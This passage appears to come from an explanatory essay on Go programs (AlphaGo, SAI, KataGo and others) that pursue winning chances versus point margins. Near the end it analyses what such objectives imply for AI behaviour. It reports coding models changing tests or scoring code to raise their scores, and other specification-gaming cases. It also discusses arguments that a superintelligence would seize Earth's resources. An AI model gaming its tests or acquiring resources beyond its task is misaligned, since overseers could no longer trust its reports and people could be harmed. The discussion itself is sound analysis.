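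Another compromise was to divide the average score by its standard deviation, so a riskier move needed a higher average to be chosen. In April 2006 a contributor to the GNU Go mailing list asked whether this was the same as choosing the best chance of winning. Farnebäck (2006), in *MonteGNU. Stat questions*, replied that it was if the scores followed a bell curve, which they do not. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for move A and 8.9 / 17.6 = 0.5 for move B, so the method correctly picks A. On a bell curve, A's ratio corresponds to a 91% chance of winning, which is nearly right. B's corresponds to 69%, well above the true 40%, because its few huge wins still inflate the ratio.

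MoGo, a French program that soon overtook Crazy Stone, scored every simulated game 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Wang and Gelly explain the choice in a single remark in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, calling it "much more robust" than using territory but giving no match results. MoGo had ranked first of 142 programs on a 9×9 server since August 2006, but that is weak evidence for the reward, because Wang and Gelly had also made its simulated games much more realistic. Their first version, which played them almost at random, was rated 1,647 on that server, and the improved one was close to 2,200. Both versions counted wins, so comparing them doesn't show how well MoGo would have played if it had counted points.

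Within about a year, Crazy Stone switched from pursuing points to pursuing wins. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007) describes the program as choosing the move with the best winning rate, and one slide on its playing style is headed "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie came almost ten years later.

### Why counting points sometimes worked better

The programmers may have disagreed because their programs responded differently. Recording a result only as +1 or −1 discards information, which hurts a program that runs few simulations. Suppose the scores of simulated games follow a bell curve, and one move is slightly better than another. In a level game, a program that counts wins needs about 57% more simulations to tell the moves apart as reliably as one that averages scores. When the program is ahead by two standard deviations, saturation means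 it needs nearly eight times as many simulations as one that averages scores, which avoids the problem.

In simulations, a careless move can kill a large group and swing the score by 60 points. That accident affects the total as much as 120 half-point wins. If the program counts only wins, the accident changes at most one result. This is probably what Wang and Gelly meant by "robust".

A program also needs a decent estimate of its chance of winning before it can maximise it. Chen built an experimental version of Go Intellect that did so without any simulated games. Once all the groups were safe and at least 100 moves had been played, it used the formula

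chance of winning = ½ × (1 + lead / *F*)

where *F* is the number of empty points along borders that the players have not yet closed. (If the lead was larger than *F*, the program treated the result as certain.) A lead of 20 points with 40 such border points gives 75%, although Chen noted that a human expert would consider a 20-point lead at move 130 almost a sure win. The experimental version did well when no groups were in danger. When some were, it played slightly worse than the version that counted territory, because it could not judge how the fights would end. Those are the positions in which a player most needs to choose safety over points, so the better objective was of little use without better judgement. Chen got steadier gains by leaving territory as the main objective and making the program less aggressive when it was probably winning.

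Points can be a better reward than wins in Carcassonne, a game in which players build a landscape from 72 tiles drawn at random and score for completed roads, cities and monasteries. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (Galván and Simpson, 2021) compared the two rewards. In 50-game matches, a tree search rewarded by the difference in scores won 48–2 and 45–4 against one rewarded only for winning. The rules may explain much of this. A player who completes a city keeps the points permanently, so collecting points is usually also a safe way to win, whereas in Go, 20 points of territory can disappear when one group dies.

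### Leela Zero Score

Unlike AlphaGo, none of these older programs trained a neural network through self-play. Pasqualini and colleagues built a points-seeking program that did, *Leela Zero Score*, and first described it in a paper of the same name. They started from Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's method, and trained it on a 9×9 board to predict the final score instead of the winner. Turning a one-point loss into a one-point win was then worth no more than turning a 20-point win into a 22-point win. Winning games still determined whether a new network replaced the previous one. Training took 1.4 million self-play games.

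The program learned to play Go properly, but a strong amateur beat it in 14 of 15 games. The amateur also studied its style and found that it could not sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning. In balanced positions, it sometimes tried for more points when a narrow win was available, and lost.

Pasqualini and colleagues also matched it against four networks of increasing strength that had been trained on wins. The last column converts each result into a difference in rating with the standard Elo formula:

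| Win-trained opponent | Games won by Leela Zero Score | Implied Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 98.5% | +727 |
| Second | 92.5% | +436 |
| Third | 48% | −14 |
| Strongest | 15.5% | −295 |

So a program that pursues only points can still easily beat weaker programs that pursue wins. A comparison with a similarly trained program that pursues wins is more informative. The researchers used SAI, which had gone through nearly the same training process with wins as its target, and whose 9×9 version Morandin and colleagues describe as superhuman. The researchers ran 207 matches of 20 games between networks from the two training runs and calculated a rating for each network.

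Leela Zero Score was weaker throughout. After the first 200,000 training games, its rating stayed roughly 1,500 Elo points below SAI's. According to the Elo formula, the best score-trained network would beat the best SAI network about once in 5,600 games. Nobody played enough games to observe that rate directly. The estimate comes from linking many matches between more evenly paired networks, so the exact figure is uncertain, but errors in the links are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

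It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from greed. Leela Zero Score stopped improving early. Its developers enlarged the network after 900,000 games, but the next 400,000 brought no real progress. A network can stall, and so be rated lower, because its target rewards the wrong moves, because the target is harder to learn, or because settings that suit predictions between −1 and +1 do not suit scores that range over dozens of points. The amateur's games are better evidence of greed because they show the kind of mistake the program made, but there are only 15 of them, and one person judged them.

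There was also only one training run. If a second had reached SAI's level, we would know that the first fell short by accident. A 9×9 board has room for only one or two serious fights, so a player who overreaches in one has little chance to make up the loss elsewhere. A full board gives the player more room to recover but also more fights in which to overreach, and we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. A fair test would need several runs on the full board for each target, with the settings tuned separately.

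Despite these doubts, the result agrees with Chen's lost tournament game and with the arithmetic of moves A and B. A program trained this way would have had a reason to keep the points AlphaGo gave away against Ke, but it might well have lost the game by trying to win by a larger margin. But the experiment compared only the two extremes. A program can also put winning first and use points to choose between moves that win about equally often.

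## Programs that put winning first and points second

The oldest way to stop a leading program from giving up points is dynamic komi, an imaginary komi that makes a lopsided game look close. The program still maximises its chance of winning and gets no reward for points. The game is scored with the official komi, and the opponent need not know about the imaginary one.

If the program in the earlier example, which led by 20.5 points, credited its opponent with 20.5 imaginary points, a five-point mistake would lower its winning chance by about 45 percentage points instead of 0.009.

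### Dynamic komi in Pachi

Go players had long recommended dynamic komi, but programmers were sceptical because it puts false results into the search. Baudiš tested several versions in Pachi. The simplest, which worked only in handicap games, set the imaginary komi at about seven points per handicap stone and reduced it steadily to zero by move 200. If Pachi received six stones, it started with an imaginary komi of 42 points against it, which fell to 21 by move 100.

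The most successful version adjusted the number of imaginary points according to Pachi's win rate. After each batch of simulations, Pachi gave its opponent one more point if its own win rate was above 50%, and took one back if it was below 45%. When Pachi was losing, it gave itself points instead, up to 30. It stopped giving itself points once the game was about 95% complete, because otherwise its win rate might never have fallen low enough for it to resign.

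A false komi can make a program take unnecessary risks. Suppose White expects to win by 20.5 points and credits Black with 20 of them. A move that guarantees a win by 16.5 now counts as a loss. A gamble that wins by 24.5 half the time and loses otherwise has a win rate of 50%, so the program chooses the gamble over the guaranteed win. Baudiš limited the adjustment with a ratchet. If Pachi's win rate fell below 45% while it was giving its opponent imaginary points, it never gave that many again. The ratchet mattered most near the end of the game, when one extra point can turn a nearly certain win into a nearly certain loss.

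Against an otherwise identical Pachi, the version that followed the win rate won 54.2% of its games at 3.6 minutes per game and 59.4% at 20 minutes. A version that followed the average score of the playouts won only 46%. Against GNU Go, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain seemed to grow with thinking time, which is curious because more simulations should reduce random error. Bias in the playouts, which extra simulations do not remove, may have been part of the problem.

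In handicap games, dynamic komi that followed the win rate helped Pachi both when it received stones and when it gave them, while the simple version helped only when Pachi received them. All these tests measured wins, so they do not show how many slack moves dynamic komi removed.

The method also mixes results from different komi values in one search tree. Baudiš found little harm in this and later conjectured that search trees generally tolerate such changes. But Pachi's win rate was no longer a useful estimate of its chance of winning, because the program kept pushing the rate towards 50%. The size of the false komi became a rough estimate of the lead instead.

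### A network for 41 komi values

AlphaGo's value network could not use a false komi because it predicted the winner only for a komi of 7.5. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that gives 41 win probabilities for every position, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. The researchers built it for CGI, a Go program from National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan.

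The network was trained on 30 million self-play games, each continued until every intersection had a clear owner. If Black finished three points ahead on the board, the game counted as a Black win for every komi up to 2.5 and as a loss from 3.5 upwards. Each game therefore supplied results for 41 komi values. A second set of outputs predicted who would own each intersection at the end.

The network learned from this data that Go scores move in two-point steps. In one position, it gave Black a 60.0% chance of winning with a komi of 1.5 and 59.9% with 2.5, but 51.2% with 3.5.

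CGI with this network, which has both 41 komi values and an ownership map, won 67.6% of 500 fast games against the same program with a single-komi network. The extra komi values explain only part of the gain. A network with the 41 komi values but no ownership map won 60.4%, and one with the map but a single komi did about as well.

Training with a fixed komi can also make a program lose a game played with a different komi. Wu and colleagues give the example of the Japanese program DeepZenGo, which lost to Mi Yuting in March 2017 in a game with a komi of 6.5 after its network had learned with 7.5. This is rare, since only 0.78% of the 6.5-komi games they collected from the KGS server ended in a half-point win for Black, the only result that an extra point of komi would reverse.

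They then used the network for dynamic komi. Pachi's method moved one point at a time, but CGI could look up the komi that would bring its win rate to between 45% and 55% and move towards it in one step. They tested several methods in games where CGI gave an older version of itself one to four stones:

| Stones given | No dynamic komi | Following the win rate, one point at a time | Following the average playout score | Using the 41 komi values |
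|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 9.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |

Each figure comes from 250 games, so the gains from the new method are clear only at handicaps of three and four stones. In even games, the program won 83.2% with the new method and 80.8% without dynamic komi, a difference well within the margin of error.

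Dynamic komi evidently needs retuning for each program. Baudiš's best method did not help CGI, but the one that had weakened Pachi did. Wu and colleagues think adjusting komi one point at a time was too slow for a value network, whose estimates change much more with komi than playout estimates do.

It would also have done little about AlphaGo's last slack moves. CGI applied only a fraction of the adjustment, and the fraction shrank as the game went on:

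fraction = 1 / (1 + exp(8 × (move number / 361 − 0.45)))

The correction is 97% at the start of the game, 50% around move 162 and 10% by move 260. Wu and colleagues reasoned that win rates are more accurate late in the game and so need less correction. That makes sense if the goal is to win, but a program leading by 2.5 points at move 260 would still have almost no reason to keep two of them, because it would win by half a point without them.

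### SAI's curve

SAI, whose curve of winning chances appeared earlier, also estimates its chance of winning under any komi. Its network outputs two numbers for this, the lead and *β*, instead of 41.

Morandin and colleagues objected to using a single game to produce results for many komi values, because the winner may have given up points it did not need. Those points would count as lost under every other komi and distort the training data. They therefore had SAI play extra games. During self-play, each position had a 2% chance of starting a new game, with the komi reset so that SAI's network evaluated the position as even. Every point then mattered to both players. The training target was still only who won, so SAI learned to estimate the score without being rewarded for points.

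When SAI chooses a move, it can average its chance of winning over a range of imaginary komi values. Two settings, *λ* and *μ*, determine the ends of the range. A setting of 0 means the real komi, 1 means the komi that would make the current position level, and values in between move the win probability part of the way towards 50%. With both at 0, SAI chooses moves as AlphaGo did. With both at 1, it treats every position as level, which is dynamic komi at full strength.

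The setting *λ* = 1, *μ* = 0 averages over the range from the real komi to the komi that would make the game even. In the example with a 20.5-point lead, keeping all the points then scores 94.4%, and giving up five scores 75.2%. A search can easily detect that difference.

Averaging also makes the reckless gamble less attractive. A guaranteed win by 16.5 points is still a win under about 80% of the imaginary komi values between zero and 20.5, so it scores about 80%, compared with 50% for the gamble. With both settings at 1, the guaranteed win scores almost nothing, so SAI takes the gamble.

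Morandin and colleagues tested these settings on a 9×9 board with three strong SAI networks. Their weakest opponent was an earlier network that they judged to be better than a strong amateur but below professional level. These are the results when the strong networks played White:

| *λ* | *μ* | When SAI used the setting | Games won | Average margin in games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always | 97.2% | 7.5 |
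| 0.5 | 0 | Always | 96.8% | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Win probability above 50% | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0 | Always | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| 1 | 0 | Win probability above 50% | 95.5% | 23.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Win probability above 50% | 90.7% | 36.2 |
| 1 | 1 | Always | 80.8% | 31.2 |

The most extreme setting quadrupled the margin but made SAI lose about one game in six. A milder setting, *λ* = 0.5 used only when SAI was ahead, more than doubled the margin with no measurable loss of games. Another, *λ* = 1, tripled the margin and lowered the win rate by less than two percentage points.

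The greediest setting did not even produce the largest wins. Because the adjustment was always on, SAI treated the position as level when it was behind and did not look hard enough for a way to win. Turning the adjustment off in those positions improved both the win rate and the margin.

Greedy play reduced the win rate far more against an equal opponent. When the strong networks played Black against themselves, they won 30% of games with normal play and only 0.5% at the greediest setting. When they used *λ* = 1 and *μ* = 0 only above a 70% win probability, they won 32%, which is no worse than normal.

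### A blind test of slack moves

In July 2019 Morandin and colleagues checked whether SAI played fewer slack moves. AlphaGo had not been released, so they used a strong version of Leela Zero, which also plays only to win. Leela Zero played White in 200 games against the weak network and won them all. With *λ* = 1 and *μ* = 0, SAI's strongest network had won 194 of 200 games as White against the same opponent.

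Two strong amateurs, ranked 3-dan and 4-dan, separately reviewed 20 randomly chosen wins from each program, which had been shuffled together with the names removed. They estimated the score of each game and noted whether the winner had played any moves that lost points.

| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Games without slack moves | 11 of 20 (55%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

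A gap this large in the number of games without slack moves would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.013). The amateurs' scores differed by 1.5 points on average, far less than the gap between the programs. When Morandin and colleagues kept only the 32 games that both judges marked as reliably scored, the average margins were still 6.0 and 15.0 points.

However, Leela Zero and SAI differ in more than how they value points, so the test does not isolate the effect of the setting. A better comparison would have used SAI with the setting on and off. The earlier results partly provide this comparison, because SAI's strong networks won by an average of 7.5 points with the setting off and 16.6 with it on. Those margins are close to the ones in the blind test, so the setting probably explains most of the difference in margin. No similar comparison is available for the slack moves.

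The sample also contained only wins, so it excluded any game that SAI lost by taking a risk to gain points, though SAI lost no more often with the setting on than with it off. The two amateurs who judged the play were much weaker than the programs, and could have missed subtle losses or mistaken a useful exchange for a wasted point, as professionals sometimes did with AlphaGo.

### What SAI's margin hid

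When SAI played humans, Morandin and colleagues turned the adjustment off because they mainly wanted the program to win. As expected, it seemed to play some slack moves. One match shows that a narrow win can be a poor measure of a program's strength.

The opponent was Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur with a European rating close to Fan Hui's. SAI won the first game by 2.5 points, although its own estimates suggest it had started giving up points at move 20. After each SAI win, the organisers moved the komi two points further against it:

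| Game | SAI's colour | Points against SAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 0 | SAI won by 2.5 |
| 2 | White | 2 | SAI won by resignation |
| 3 | White | 4 | SAI won by resignation |
| 4 | White | 6 | Oh won by resignation |
| 5 | Black | 6 | SAI won by 1.5 |

The four-point handicap changed SAI's objective. Under the new komi, SAI had a reason to keep points that it could previously lose and still win. The first result alone therefore wrongly suggested that four points would be enough to beat it. The five games do not measure SAI's true advantage, because the sample is small and Oh missed a winning sequence in the third.

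### KataGo's bonus for points

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, who posted as lightvector in the earlier forum debate, adds a small bonus for points to the reward for winning. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) presents the bonus as a way to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and better at handicap games, rather than to win more even games.

KataGo's search tries to maximise the average of this quantity, its utility:

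utility = sign(*x*) + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*)

Here *x* is the final margin, and sign(*x*) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as in AlphaGo. In the second part, the bonus, *b* is the width of the board, 19 on a full board, and *c* sets how much points matter. *x*₀ is the score that KataGo's network predicts at the start of each search, so the bonus is positive when the result is better than predicted and negative when it is worse.

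Suppose *c* = 0.5 and a move is sure to gain five points more than expected. The bonus is

0.5 × (2/π) × arctan(5/19) = 0.082.

A certain win is worth 2 more than a certain loss, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. Five sure points are therefore worth as much as about 4.1 percentage points of winning chance. When the program with a 20.5-point lead gives up five points, its winning chance falls by less than 1/400 of that amount.

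The arctangent flattens out far from *x*₀, so 40 extra points are worth only about 18 percentage points, not 33. This discourages KataGo from chasing huge but unlikely gains. The bonus does not saturate as the win probability does, because *x*₀ moves with the expected score. The next five points therefore matter about as much when KataGo is 40 points ahead as when the game is level.

The bonus always stays between −*c* and +*c*. With *c* = 0.5, any certain win is worth more than 0.5 and any certain loss less than −0.5, so a sure win always ranks above a sure loss, whatever the margins. KataGo also avoids the reckless gamble from the Pachi example. If the gamble loses by 1.5 points when it fails, it is worth about −0.10, while the guaranteed win by 16.5 points is worth 0.93.

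Still, KataGo will accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for enough points, so it does not strictly put winning first. In the earlier safety example, a program gave up seven points to settle a dangerous fight and raised its chance of winning from 95.3% to 99.3%. For KataGo, that increase is worth 0.08 and the seven points are worth 0.11, so it would keep the points and lose about four more games in 100. With these numbers, KataGo would choose safety only if *c* were below about 0.36. Wu began the main training run with *c* = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

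Baudiš had used a weaker form of the same idea in Pachi. Four per cent of the value of each simulated game depended on the score, so the whole range of possible margins counted for about as much as five points do in KataGo. This would often be enough to choose between two otherwise equal moves, and it was very unlikely to make the program take serious risks. But noise in the playouts could easily hide such a small difference.

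### Predicting the score without pursuing it

KataGo's network also predicts the final score and the owner of each intersection. These predictions are useful in training even if the program never tries to win by a larger margin. When AlphaGo Zero lost a training game, its network received only a −1 as the result, so it took many games to learn which part of the board it had misjudged. KataGo's training compares the predicted owner of each intersection with the final board, which pinpoints errors such as counting a dead corner as alive.

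Wu measured the benefit by training a version without these predictions for about two days. It was 190 Elo points weaker than the full version after the same amount of computation. Equivalently, the predictions made learning about 1.65 times as fast. CGI's ownership map had brought a similar benefit, and CGI still chose moves by their chance of winning.

Wu did not report an experiment in which KataGo predicts the score but ignores it when choosing moves, so we don't know whether the bonus for points makes KataGo stronger or weaker in even games. The bonus clearly does not prevent very strong play. After 19 days of training, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the training computation.

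The bonus may also help during training. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, KataGo plays all its training games to the end, partly because it needs the final score. Wu points out that the bonus still distinguishes good moves from bad ones after the winner is clear. To save time, KataGo searches less and keeps fewer positions for training once one side's chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns.

An expected final score is an imperfect measure of the lead because it depends on how the players play from there. In the forum discussion *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's author noted that different training runs produced slightly more aggressive or cautious programs, and these small differences added up over a game. He proposed instead reporting how far the position was from a fair game. This is essentially the lead that SAI estimates, the number of points that would make the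 position even.

### KataGo in 2026 and the match with Shin Jin-seo

KataGo is still in development. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, began recording data for experimental networks that would estimate the value of each possible move. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, fixed bugs and improved Mac support, according to KataGo's release notes. By August, the game-review program KaTrain included version 1.18.1.

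The largest recent change came in summer 2026, when the KataGo project released networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Fewer misreadings should make slack moves less dangerous, as lightvector had argued. These announcements concern the networks and the software, not a new objective, but a current copy of KataGo may not weight points exactly as the 2020 training run did.

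Wu designed the bonus partly for handicap games, and KataGo's training prepares it for them. In 5% of its training games, Black gets extra moves at the start, up to three on a full board. The komi varies from game to game, and the network receives it as an input.

In July 2026, KataGo gave a two-stone handicap to Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match in Seoul. KataGo won the first game by resignation after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Shin won the second by 4.5 points. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

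Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). On that estimate, KataGo recovered roughly 12 points in the second game and five in the third. In the second game, Shin planned to protect his starting lead, so he chose a long, well-studied corner sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He also had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

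羊城晚报 adds that when a program leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents now assume it has an answer ready. Strong players therefore avoid fights, and may lose points by doing so.

The match shows that KataGo can give the best human player a serious handicap. Professionals at Wuzhen had doubted that AlphaGo could do this as well as its rating implied. The match does not show how much the bonus for points contributed, because KataGo also has a stronger network and practice in handicap games. Having KataGo give the same handicaps with *c* set to zero would test this directly.

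## What the slack moves show about objectives and machine behaviour

### What an objective leaves out

The most common lesson drawn from AlphaGo's endgames is that a machine gives no weight to anything its objective omits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and writes about the risks of very capable AI, drew this lesson during the match with Lee Sedol. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that people had expected a strong player to build a visible lead early. But AlphaGo's objective did not include territory, and the best way to win turned out not to require such a lead. He called this an "unforeseen maximum".

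The games support a weaker version of the lesson. AlphaGo took plenty of territory, because nobody can win at Go without it. It gave up points only when they barely affected its estimated chance of winning. The policy network then largely determined its moves, and in the early versions that network imitated humans, who tend to keep their points. So behaviour that the objective leaves out can persist because it is useful or because the program learned it from its training data.

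KataGo and SAI keep more of their points than AlphaGo did because their builders changed what the search maximises. Both are also computer programs, so being one doesn't by itself explain AlphaGo's slack moves, which VentureBeat called a quirk of its "computerized nature".

We also can't predict a program's exact move just from knowing its objective. Yudkowsky suggested thinking of AlphaGo as a time machine that always outputs a move leading to a win. This works well for predicting the result, but when 50 moves all win, it doesn't help us predict which one AlphaGo will choose. We need the details of the search and the networks to explain why AlphaGo chose a one-point move over a 1.25-point move in its last game against Lee.

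Yudkowsky also argued that when a professional prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the professional misjudged one of them. With a slack move, this reasoning leads people to look for a hidden benefit that may not exist. He wrote most of the post before AlphaGo lost the fourth game, then added that the loss had at least partly invalidated it. He now thought most of AlphaGo's seemingly stupid moves were too clever for humans to understand, but a few really were stupid. Many slack moves are neither, because they make no difference to AlphaGo's objective.

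### The right objective and the wrong yardstick

The slack moves can look like specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

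NIST, the US standards agency, describes a 2025 case in which researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, saw models that write and run code try to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. The models often succeeded.

| Case | What people wanted | What the score measured | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego stacking | Red block on top of blue | Height of the red block's bottom face | Flipped the red block over |
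| Coding tasks | A real solution | Results from the tests and scoring code | Changed the tests or the scoring code |
| AlphaGo | Won games | Who won | Won, sometimes by less than it could have |

The robot arm and the coding models could score well without doing what people wanted, but AlphaGo could not, because a half-point win is a win under the rules of Go. DeepMind had the right objective for a match, and the people watching were wrong to treat the margin as a sign of how well AlphaGo was playing.

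Krakovna and colleagues use AlphaGo as an example of what happens when a specification is right. They point to move 37 of the second game against Lee, which surprised Go experts and proved pivotal. In a March 2026 essay for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis recalls that commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. The same objective also produced the slack moves, many of which gained AlphaGo nothing.

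If DeepMind had rewarded AlphaGo for its margin of victory, it would have created the kind of mismatch between reward and goal that can lead to specification gaming. Chen's Go Intellect lost its tournament game this way, by chasing territory. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar failure in a boat-racing game. The designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

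Extra rewards of this kind are called shaping rewards, and designers use them to make learning easier. They are safe if they are "potential-based", which means that they cancel out over the whole game. Suppose Φ (phi) is the program's estimated lead, and after each move the program receives the change in Φ. By the end of the game, these rewards add up to

Φ(final position) − Φ(starting position).

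If the designer sets Φ to zero for every finished game, the extra rewards add up to the same total however the program plays. The program may learn faster, because a good move earns a reward immediately, but the best strategy doesn't change. A program trained this way would still have no reason to win by more than half a point. To make it keep its points, the designer has to make the final margin count, which changes the objective.

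The right objective also depends on what the program is for. A student who copied AlphaGo's late endgame moves would learn to waste points, and most students can't judge a position well enough to do that safely. The win-only objective is therefore flawed for teaching, which is partly why KataGo's author added a bonus for points. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and say there is no objective way to tell them apart.

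AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating what it can do from what it is trying to do. The difference matters for slack moves, because a program can give up points either because it lacks skill or because it isn't trying to maximise them.

### Whether a very capable system would leave resources unused

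AlphaGo's endgames have also come up in an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues against the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of resources elsewhere.

Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence giving up that much light to Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, giving a stranger $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. Likewise, a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would need a reason to leave a gap for Earth.

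This assumes that the system would otherwise use all the light. Yudkowsky argues for this partly with the example of the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn although it has no emotions. He accepts that someone could build a version that gives away a pawn or two once it is sure to win. But he says that version would not be simpler to build, so a powerful program will fight for everything by default.

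One reader doubted this and brought up Redmond's observation that AlphaGo's leads dwindled. The reader found the pattern a little strange because giving up points didn't make the win safer.

AlphaGo is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about simplicity. Rewarding only wins was the simpler design, and it produced a program that gave points away. KataGo and SAI needed an addition to that design to avoid doing the same. Stockfish usually can't search all the way to checkmate, so it compares positions using an evaluation traditionally measured in pawns. An extra pawn improves that evaluation even when the game is already won. So whether a program keeps trying to gain more when it is winning depends on how it measures progress as well as on how strong it is.

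AlphaGo gave up points without a special rule for doing so. A commenter on *The Sun is big* sketched such a rule for Stockfish, which would give up a pawn whenever its evaluation was above +20 and would stay above +15. The commenter thought this would work but agreed with Yudkowsky that it made the program more complicated.

But AlphaGo is only a useful guide to superintelligence if the conditions that made it careless with points would also hold for a superintelligence.

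**AlphaGo's objective can be fully met.** Its reward stops at +1, so once a win is certain, extra points don't increase it. MIRI's essay argues that training is unlikely to give a superintelligence such a limited goal. The superintelligence may end up with a hundred goals, and using more energy could probably always serve at least one of them a little better.

When a program is almost certain to achieve its main goal, a very small extra goal can determine what it does with the surplus. If KataGo's bonus for points were 100 times smaller, five points would still be worth more than four times the winning chance that the program with a 20.5-point lead would lose by giving them up.

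That can also work in humanity's favour. Some commenters on the essay cite an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that a superintelligence might care about humans a little. If sparing Earth would barely interfere with its other goals, caring a little may be enough. Others reply that it may not be enough to outweigh other uses of Earth, or that the system might care about a distorted version of what humans want. AlphaGo can't help settle this, because its objective doesn't reward either taking points or leaving them to the opponent.

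**AlphaGo's surplus points have no other use.** It can't save them for its next game or exchange them for anything, whereas energy and matter can serve many purposes. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI could take both Earth's resources and those elsewhere. Leaving Earth alone would mean giving up a small amount of resources, and the site compares an AI that takes them anyway to humans who destroy chimpanzee habitat despite having plenty of land of their own.

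Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are less sure that human extinction follows from this reasoning. They point out that states seek power without wiping out every rival, perhaps because states care at least modestly about the welfare of people in other states. They leave open how strong the general argument is.

**The builders are content with the result.** MIRI's essay argues that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. DeepMind chose between versions of AlphaGo by counting wins, so the lost points gave it no reason to replace the program. But other people wanted a program that also played for points, and they built one. AlphaGo shows that a program that gives up points can be the best in the world, but not that every developer will be satisfied with one.

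Yudkowsky also argues that satisficing, or settling for any result that is good enough, is unstable. A satisficer might build a second system that maximises, because that would also be good enough. This argument applies less directly to AlphaGo, which was not a satisficer and couldn't build anything or rewrite itself. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, which has an upper limit, and it would favour a 99% chance over a 95% chance if its search could tell them apart.

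The points AlphaGo gave up were of little use to its opponents, who still lost. Commenters disagreed about whether similar gains against the chess engine Stockfish are worth anything. One said that anyone who only wants to capture a few pawns can easily do so, and another replied that the pawns are worthless once the game is lost. Whether humans would benefit from what a superintelligence left them depends on whether it included what they need to survive.

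### Removing the last doubt

A system with a limited goal may keep using resources even after it reaches that goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will continue as long as checking has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected value. Bostrom makes the same argument in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises the argument with ten paperclips.

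Suppose the agent begins with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent's objective subtracts nothing for a check, it never has a reason to stop. If the objective subtracts the equivalent of 0.001 percentage points for each check, the agent stops after the third, because the fourth would gain only 0.0009. A small penalty is enough to end the checking, but the agent ignores any harm to other people that its objective doesn't include.

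Like Bostrom's agent, AlphaGo uses resources to remove doubt about the outcome, but it does so by giving up points to settle a dangerous fight rather than by gathering more. When extra points would make a win more certain, AlphaGo tries to gain them.

AlphaGo gives up points when its search can no longer detect what they would add to its chance of winning. A program with the same objective and perfectly accurate estimates would keep even points that add almost nothing, if it had no better use for the move. AlphaGo's losses in such positions are therefore partly due to imprecise estimates, and a more capable version might give up fewer points. This is a reason not to expect much more capable systems to leave resources unused in the same way, even if their goals are equally limited.

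In the last few moves of a game, a program may be able to read every continuation to the end. If one continuation wins by half a point and another by 2.5 points, both wins are certain, and even a perfect player with AlphaGo's objective has no reason to choose the larger one. Making the program stronger would therefore not eliminate all slack moves.

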